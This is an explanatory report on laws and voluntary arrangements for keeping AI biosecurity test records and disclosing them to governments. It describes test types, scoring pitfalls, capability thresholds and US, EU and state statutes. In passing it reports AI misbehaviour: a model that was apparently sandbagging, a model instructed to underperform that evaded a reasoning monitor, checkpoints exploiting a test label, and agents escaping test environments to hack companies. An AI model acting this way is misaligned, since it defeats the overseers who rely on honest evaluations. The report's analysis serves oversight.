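# Mandatory retention and government disclosure of AI biosecurity test protocols and results

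## Biosecurity tests of AI models and the records they produce

Mandatory retention and disclosure legally requires developers of advanced AI models to keep the full record of certain safety tests and show it to a government. A biosecurity test checks whether a model could help someone obtain, make or release a harmful biological agent, or whether the model's safeguards prevent this. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), and have outside evaluators run more. They then publish a summary, or model report, which they usually call a system card.

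### Kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. For ProtocolQA, the question-writers plant an error in a published laboratory procedure, describe the failed result and ask how to fix the procedure. A harmless question might concern a routine DNA-copying reaction run at the wrong temperature. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version with 108 questions that require short written answers. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take the test and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its reference score. GPT-6 Astra, then the company's flagship model, scored 41.36%. The records from such a test are the questions, the model's answers, the marks and the scientists' results.

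A model's good score on a written test does not show that a person would get further with the model than without it. Whether they would is an open question, according to a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with the model compared with other resources, such as internet search, and measuring it takes a controlled trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The same design works with a harmless task, such as planning how to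 grow baker's yeast.

Of the seven developers that the Future of Life Institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this sort. OpenAI now cites wet-lab uplift studies as well. A trial produces more material than a benchmark does, including recruitment records, participants' work, their conversations with the model, the rubric and the grades. Those conversations can be worth reviewing later. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the research organisation RAND re-examined the transcripts of one wet-lab trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire.

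In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model freely. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to see whether the model would come up with sensitive ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of the exercise. The experts wrote an internal report, and OpenAI published their overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to something harmful. An exercise like this may produce only session logs and the experts' written opinion, without a score.

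Agent tasks test whether a model can use tools to complete many steps of work by itself. Turner also quotes OpenAI's account of a harmless example by Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once the run began. The same work in a real laboratory would take several weeks. The test produces a long log of actions and their results, which is harder to grade than an answer sheet. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result on this task.

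The remaining kind of test measures the safeguards. SecureBio's BioTIER is a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, where "dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve both medicine and harm. A well-protected model should answer an ordinary biology question and refuse a dangerous one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that an earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. The best-performing models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Developers also test their own safeguards with automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. Keeping every output of such a search would be a much larger task than keeping 108 marked answers.

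Most of these tests suit general-purpose language models, which answer in text, so testers ask whether a novice could use the advice and whether the model refuses when it should. Specialised biological design models produce DNA or RNA sequences instead, as Steph Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). For these models, the question is whether the designs would work, and even a fairly small model may be capable. The two groups are starting to overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general models that design proteins using only reasoning and code, though specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory.

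### Protocol, raw output, score and conclusion

A test record consists of the test protocol, the raw output, the score and the conclusion. The protocol is the full description of how the testers ran the test: the questions or tasks, the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the marking rules and the planned analysis. The raw output is what the model and any human participants produced. The score summarizes that output as a number, and the conclusion is the developer's interpretation of that number.

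OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory know-how. The expert baseline is 80%, the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63.33% (38 of 60), but it had refused many questions that it may have been able to answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer given for safety reasons as a success, the score rose to 90.00% (54 of 60). SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculations, which here would give roughly 38 out of 44, or 86%. Readers therefore need the protocol's rule for refusals to tell whether Astra scored above or below the baseline.

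The same test gave yet another result in October 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved life-science organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as Astra and no extra training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3% before any adjustment, compared with Astra's 63.3%. The score rose when OpenAI changed the threshold at which the model declines to answer.

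Smaller details of the protocol can affect scores too. On the day of that release, OpenAI also corrected one of Astra's scores on a SecureBio benchmark from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had web search switched on and the comparison models' runs did not. The difference is small, but readers could not have known from the score alone that the test conditions differed.

Some faults in tests show up only in the raw output. In one OpenAI protein-binding test, exactly one of five candidates was right, which the testers meant to keep from the model. Astra scored 0.0%, but when OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some interim checkpoints (versions of the model saved during development) had worked out the number of right answers from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

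The record also has to identify which variant was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants built on the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start. A record that names only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore accurately list a refusal rate of either 2.1% or 100%.

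The conclusion drawn from a test depends more on judgement than any other part of the record. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the GPT-6.2 card, points out that results on OpenAI's own High-level biology tests slipped slightly from the previous model, while Sequitur found large improvements. His best guess was that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. This is one commentator's interpretation, and the scores can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Sandbagging is a plausible concern, though. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instruction also told the model to avoid detection, an automated monitor of its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. Even a complete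 set of transcripts may therefore not show whether a low score reflects the model's actual ability.

### Capability thresholds

Developers tie their conclusions to capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which a company says it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, as a precaution, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer.

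Decisions about a model's risk level still depend heavily on precaution. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran four tests related to the High level, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level without proving it. Astra passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI treated the model as High, although it suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative and says that further wet-lab studies could change its conclusion. It also regards the scores as a lower bound, because better elicitation (the prompting, tools and extra training used to bring out a model's full abilities) might have raised them.

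The thresholds for Critical are even less firmly established. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function, a harmless stand-in for more dangerous design work. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary. Astra scored 0.40 and also fell short on the other three Critical tests.

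OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps High and Critical tests separate and again places the company's new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at High. It adds that OpenAI was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6 is also at High.

Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns weapons that already exist in some form, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold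 Clarification*, the newer test is whether the model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but to an outsider the new wording looks like a higher bar. Anyone comparing two of the company's decisions would need to know which version applied to each.

In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 with the same protections. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recounts that Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, after automated tests and tests run with people. In the June 2026 card for *Claude Fable 5* and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its "not CB-2" judgement but described it as much less clear than for earlier models. A regulator that received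 only the label would not learn of this uncertainty, or that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### Retention, disclosure and publication

Retention is the duty to keep the test record intact for a set period, whether or not anyone asks for it. Disclosure to government means giving an authority the record or access to it. Publication means making material available to everyone. If a developer ran each question in the 60-question test described earlier 32 times, it might keep all 1,920 answers, along with the questions, the marking rules and the internal memo on the result. It might then show a regulator everything except the wording of a few sensitive questions, and publish only one paragraph and a score.

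A law can require retention, disclosure to government, or publication without requiring the others. A retention rule alone preserves evidence for a later inquiry but gives the government no immediate access to it. Under a disclosure rule alone, the government sees only what the developer happened to keep. Publication rules reach the widest audience but usually provide the least detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that model reports often leave out basic details of method.

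The developer may not hold the whole record either. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the model's public release. On 2 December it posted a summary with a link to its full technical report. SecureBio ran the tests using its own methods, so a duty that covered only OpenAI's files could miss SecureBio's working notes and raw logs.

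## Why a government might need more than the public report

People who want a government to see the full test record, not only the model report, give several reasons. Only the developer holds the evidence, and it has a financial interest in how the results look. Governments know things about real threats that companies do not. Someone has to compare companies, and investigators may need the record after something has gone wrong. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

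### What public reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) provides the best measure of how much outsiders can see. It compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the proposed reporting standard. STREAM is a checklist of 28 items, such as the number of questions and the exact model version. At most 23 items apply to any single test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated ones.

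For each item, Reed and colleagues took the best treatment from any of the three reports. This composite at least partly met 16 of the 23 items, including eight fully. Each report alone did worse. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for the ProtocolQA troubleshooting test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19.

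No report met the other seven items. None gave an example question, described the elicitation in full, or stated concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. These gaps make the scores hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but without an example, readers cannot tell whether the questions require planning or only recalling facts. Without the elicitation details, outsiders cannot judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak prompting.

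In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is rough for the virology test because the experts had taken a harder version.

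These figures describe unusually open companies. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, and some other developers had published nothing on their flagship models. The scoring also involved judgement, although the team sent its assessments to the three companies for comment. The scoring covered only question benchmarks, not uplift trials or expert red-teaming.

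Practice has changed since then. Reed and colleagues urged OpenAI to publish the indicative thresholds it was using internally, and the GPT-6 Astra report now includes them. No one appears to have published similar scores for 2026 reports, so the 2025 figures are a baseline and cannot show how much a current report omits.

The comparison supports the claim that developers hold evidence that outsiders need, but it does not establish that a government must receive it. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers show an independent third party any details too sensitive to publish, and that the third party then state publicly whether the developer followed good practice. The third party could be either a government institute or a private evaluator.

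### A virology score that hid an improvement

The o3 report contains a good example of what a reader can miss. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Both models scored 59%, so a reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and the newer o3 scored 44%.

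The easier format can hide such a difference. Suppose a question asks why a dough failed to rise, and the causes were old yeast and water that was too hot. A model that knows only about the yeast gets full marks in the easier format, but needs to know both causes to get them in the harder one. If o3 improved mainly by completing knowledge that o1 already had in part, its score in the easier format would barely rise. Reed and colleagues suggest that this version of the test may simply have reached its limit.

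OpenAI stated which format it had used but did not explain how that choice might affect the result. Only a reader who knew the test well would have seen that "59% and 59%" left the question open. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so the episode is not evidence of bad faith.

It shows which parts of a record a reviewer would need. A reviewer who read the protocol would have seen that the test used the easier format and asked for the harder one. The stored answers would not have been enough, because each model had picked only one option per question. Someone had to run the test again, which requires access to the model as well as the files.

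### Commercial reasons to present results well

A developer that reports a worrying result may have to delay a product or restrict its use. McCaslin and colleagues point to industries in which companies with similar incentives misled the public. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars. Merck obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Tobacco companies promoted smoking as safe for decades, using flawed research and selective funding.

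Most industries with dangerous products do not leave the final judgement to the manufacturer. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that AI developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and too often put their profits first.

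There is much less evidence that AI developers have slanted their biosecurity results. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research on selective disclosure, including reports that give results only for models with their safeguards switched on. Such reports understate how dangerous a model would be if someone found a jailbreak. In ordinary performance tests, companies have also tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues say only that these habits might spread to safety testing in future.

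Developers also publish findings that are unfavourable to them. OpenAI disclosed the flaw in its retired protein-binding test, and Anthropic disclosed its doubts about Mythos 5. These examples don't show what a company has left out, but they are some evidence that model reports are more than advertising.

Haste may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. Developers often write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams and outside evaluators involved, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that this makes errors and misjudgements more likely. A second reader with the full record could catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate omissions, so the case for review does not depend on proving that anyone has cheated.

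### What a government could add

Intelligence agencies may know which groups want a biological weapon, what training they have and which materials they can get. A developer without that knowledge could test for the wrong attacker. For example, it might measure how much a model helps complete beginners when the likelier danger is a small team with some laboratory experience.

The United States already has a way to bring such knowledge into tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and a taskforce of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency,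 NIST.

NIST does not name the risk areas that CAISI tests or describe a case in which secret information changed a result. Any such case might itself be secret, so outsiders have little way to check how much such information helps. If it helps a lot, officials should see the protocol while the developer can still change the test, because they can do little with a finished score.

The argument about comparing developers has firmer support. All three companies in the 2025 study used some version of SecureBio's virology test, but they reported it differently. Google gave confidence intervals, which show the statistical uncertainty in a score, but left out the expert results. OpenAI and Anthropic included the expert results but left out confidence intervals. A reader could not be sure the three scores were comparable, whereas a body with all three protocols could spot the mismatches and ask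 for a rerun.

A government can compare models from every developer if a legislature requires them all to take part. A private evaluator can also compare models, as SecureBio did when it tested o1 and o3 under the same conditions, but it sees only the models that developers choose to show it. A common reporting format would let any reader make at least a basic comparison.

The plainest reason to keep records is to help investigators reconstruct an incident. If someone used a model in an attack, investigators would want to know what the developer had learned about its abilities before release and whether the tests had missed something. Companies have already had to reconstruct other failures this way. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked into other companies, and Sanger says virtually all the known cases were discovered after the fact.

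US agencies now give some advice on preserving this kind of evidence. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include preserving a model's weights and its training, testing and deployment environments as far as an investigation requires.

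The guidance concerns AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions directed by an adversary do not count. Ordinary biological misuse seems to fall outside the definition, because a person who asks a model for help with a pathogen is instructing it.

For investigators, a duty to keep the record and a power to demand it later would be enough, even if no government had held it all along. This claim therefore supports retention more strongly than routine disclosure.

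### What the voluntary arrangements cover

Governments already receive some of this material without a mandate. Reed and colleagues note that several developers share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. In the United States, MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

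The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which few outside testers receive. These versions let evaluators measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses.

Even so, NIST mainly describes access to models. It also mentions information-sharing, but no duty on developers to keep their test records or hand them over. A government test can check a developer's conclusion without revealing how the developer reached it. The agreements also cover only the companies that sign them, and Meta is not among the five.

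Sanger describes the UK AI Security Institute as far bigger and more powerful than its American counterpart. The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the lab has £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies commit the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's resources. That may suit joint research, but it would make it awkward for the lab to review those companies independently.

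President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that he had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could harm American competitiveness. The signed order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Officials cannot use the order's section on this framework to create a compulsory licence or approval process.

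The order selects models by their cyber capabilities. Officials must build a classified process to assess "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold. The order never mentions biology, so a model that could give dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order does not stop officials from also examining the biological abilities of a model that qualifies, but it does not direct them to.

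The framework might go further, but the public cannot check. The White House completed it by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking capabilities, which fits the wording of the order. On the available evidence, the framework covers only cybersecurity.

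Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them too. A committee of independent board members is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

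The reports go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to send them to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while running tests that can't be compared.

Much of the oversight system does not exist yet. After meeting with signatories of the AI accord, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also aim for their board committees to meet by that January date to review compliance.

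The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Members of Congress have drafted bills that would require independent evaluation but have not agreed on which ideas to adopt.

### Objections to compulsory review

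Opponents of a mandate can reasonably ask what it would add when a government wants to know what a particular model can do, since CAISI has tested dozens of models, the largest American developers cooperate, and the accord will bring in outside auditors. Their objection is weaker on records, because none of the American arrangements described above clearly obliges a developer to keep its full biosecurity test record or to show it to officials.

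Voluntary arrangements can also disappear. Joe Biden obtained similar pledges from many of the same companies in 2023 and followed them with an executive order, which Trump overrode. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the drafters knew even then that pledges would not be enough.

A mandate might make cooperation worse. A developer that now lends CAISI an unprotected model and answers follow-up questions informally might hand the matter to its lawyers once a statute applied, and they might send only what the statute requires. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented it in AI testing. A law could also set a minimum and let CAISI negotiate deeper access with willing companies. The voluntary system has a comparable weakness, because developers are most tempted to stop sharing when their results are bad.

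Officials might misread what they receive. GPT-6 Astra's result on the laboratory know-how test, for example, fell below or above the expert baseline depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. A reviewer who relied on either score alone could hold back a useful model or approve a dangerous one. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much and too little caution. A full record makes such errors less likely than a score alone, provided the agency has staff who can interpret it.

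The government might also misuse its position. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, wrote to Trump about the unpublished framework. They warn in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that whoever reviews a model before release may gain the power to deny or restrict public access to it. They also fear regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules that apply to them at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework that the public still could not read.

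The signatories asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, not to stop reviewing models. They accepted that it might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. A disclosure law could likewise publish the rules on what officials may request and what they may do with it, and keep secret only the dangerous contents of the tests.

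## What enacted laws already require, and of whom

Under the voluntary arrangements, each developer decides what it keeps and how much it shows to officials. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have now passed laws that restrict this freedom. These laws generally require developers to assess the risks of their models and publish or file a summary. New York also adopted a stricter rule covering detailed records of individual tests, but repealed it about three months after the governor signed it.

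### New York's original rule on test records

Senator Andrew Gounardes and several colleagues introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. The legislature passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered any "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A model counted as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A smaller model also counted if it was trained using a larger model or its output (distillation) and the computing cost more than $5 million.

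Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", which was an overall safety plan rather than the protocol for a single test. The plan had to describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people from a biological weapon.

A separate clause required the developer to record the specific tests and results it used to assess the model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. For a model released in January 2027 and withdrawn in January 2029, the duty would have lasted until January 2034.

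For someone else to repeat the 60-question test of laboratory know-how described earlier, the developer would have had to keep the questions, the model version, the prompts and the rule for scoring refusals. Without that rule, another tester could give the same answers a very different score. It is less clear that the developer would have had to keep the answers. "Test results" could mean only the scores, and the clause required enough detail to repeat the procedure, rather than to let a reviewer re-mark the original run.

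Under the clause, developers had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and only for tests used in an assessment that the Act or the developer's own safety plan required. An informal experiment by research staff might therefore not have been covered.

Even the strictest version of New York's law required developers to keep the test details but not to disclose them to the government. The attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services would have received a redacted copy of the safety plan. On request, they could have seen a version with redactions only where federal law required them. The Act gave them no such right to the test records, so they would have needed another legal route, such as a lawsuit, to see them.

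### What the 2026 amendment left

New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Hochul negotiated one for the RAISE Act, S8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment repeals and replaces the whole of the original article.

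Under the new article, developers no longer have to record specific tests, keep the results for the life of the model plus five years, or describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The transparency section of the state's current code has the same wording as the amendment, based on the text reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* and verified on 24 October 2026.

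The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment moving the start to 1 January 2027 on 27 March 2026. The stricter original rule may therefore have been in force for about a week, although nothing suggests that anyone tried to apply it.

The new article contains one express retention duty, which applies when developers redact the documents they publish. They may redact where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The article does not specify when the five years begin, though the natural reading seems to be the date of publication.

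This covers far less than the original clause. Suppose a developer drafts a model report with the model's score on the 60-question test and two sample questions, then redacts the questions before publishing. It must keep those two questions for five years, but not the other 58 or any of the model's answers, because those were never in the document. If the developer had left the two samples out of the draft, it would have had nothing to keep and no redaction to explain. The rule therefore gives companies a small incentive to omit details instead of redacting them.

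The legislature also loosened the rule on misleading statements. The original Act banned developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in their safety documents. The new article bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It doesn't mention omissions. A court might still find a half-truth misleading, but a report that never mentioned a test with unfavorable results would be harder to challenge.

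The state could restore some of what it removed. DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, implements the Act and may make rules under it. The Act allows the office to consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT might use this power to ask for more detail about tests, but the wording does not mention retention, so a developer could challenge a new duty to keep complete records.

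Careful companies may keep their records anyway. *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide in the National Law Review, advises developers to preserve their evaluations, approvals and support for public statements. A company accused of making a misleading statement would want those records for its defense. This is legal advice, however, and a developer that ignored it would not necessarily break the law.

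### California's SB 53 and the Illinois law

Much of New York's new article follows SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. California also requires developers to keep redacted information for five years.

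Both laws define two groups of companies. A frontier developer is one that trains, or starts to train, a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must add information about their tests. According to Mayer Brown (2025), California requires them to include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the company's safety framework. New York requires "summaries" of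 the same four items and allows developers to publish them in a system card.

Under the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra and have to disclose only the basic facts to the public. New York's original Act would have covered such a company once it had spent $100 million on computing.

Neither state prescribes a biosecurity test, so any duty to run one comes from the developer's own safety framework. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives expert-level assistance in making or releasing a biological weapon and so materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A developer must therefore run an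 uplift trial if it promised one in its framework, but apparently needs to run only a question benchmark if that is all it promised.

This definition excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exception matters a good deal in biology because much of a model's information about the subject comes from published papers and textbooks, and its help may consist of finding the right passage and explaining why an experiment failed. The New York text does not settle whether the exception covers such help. A developer could argue that it does because the facts are public. A regulator could reply that no textbook offers advice tailored to one person's failed experiment.

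Developers also have some say over when they must report again. The duty applies to a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and in New York each large developer describes in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. For example, GPT-Rosalind-6 shares GPT-6 Astra's weights but refuses fewer biology questions. Under a framework that counted only changes to the weights, the two would be one model, even though users can get quite different help from them.

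The duties described so far produce public documents. California also requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The office must provide a confidential way to submit these summaries, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

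A company might, for instance, let its researchers use an unreleased model for several months and assess whether the model could evade the company's controls or help an employee make a weapon. Its next filing would have to summarise that assessment but could omit the questions, transcripts and marking rules. If the company later tested the same model for the risks of public release, it would publish a summary of those tests, and SB 53 would not require it to send the state a fuller version. For tests of public-release risks, which are the main concern here, California officials are therefore entitled to routine reports no more detailed than the public ones.

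New York has copied this arrangement, with summaries going to DIGIT. The state's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review, so a summary for January to March would be due by 30 April. Large developers can agree a different reasonable schedule with the office in writing. They must also register by 1 January 2027, through a portal the state has already opened.

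Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Illinois law has requirements similar to California's, which include published safety frameworks and incident reports, and adds independent audits of safety compliance. Auditors will need evidence of the tests a company ran to check whether it followed its framework, so the audits may give developers a reason to keep better records even if the law doesn't specify what those records must contain.

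### The European Union's Act and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test, which applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also add general-purpose models trained with less computation because of their capabilities or reach.

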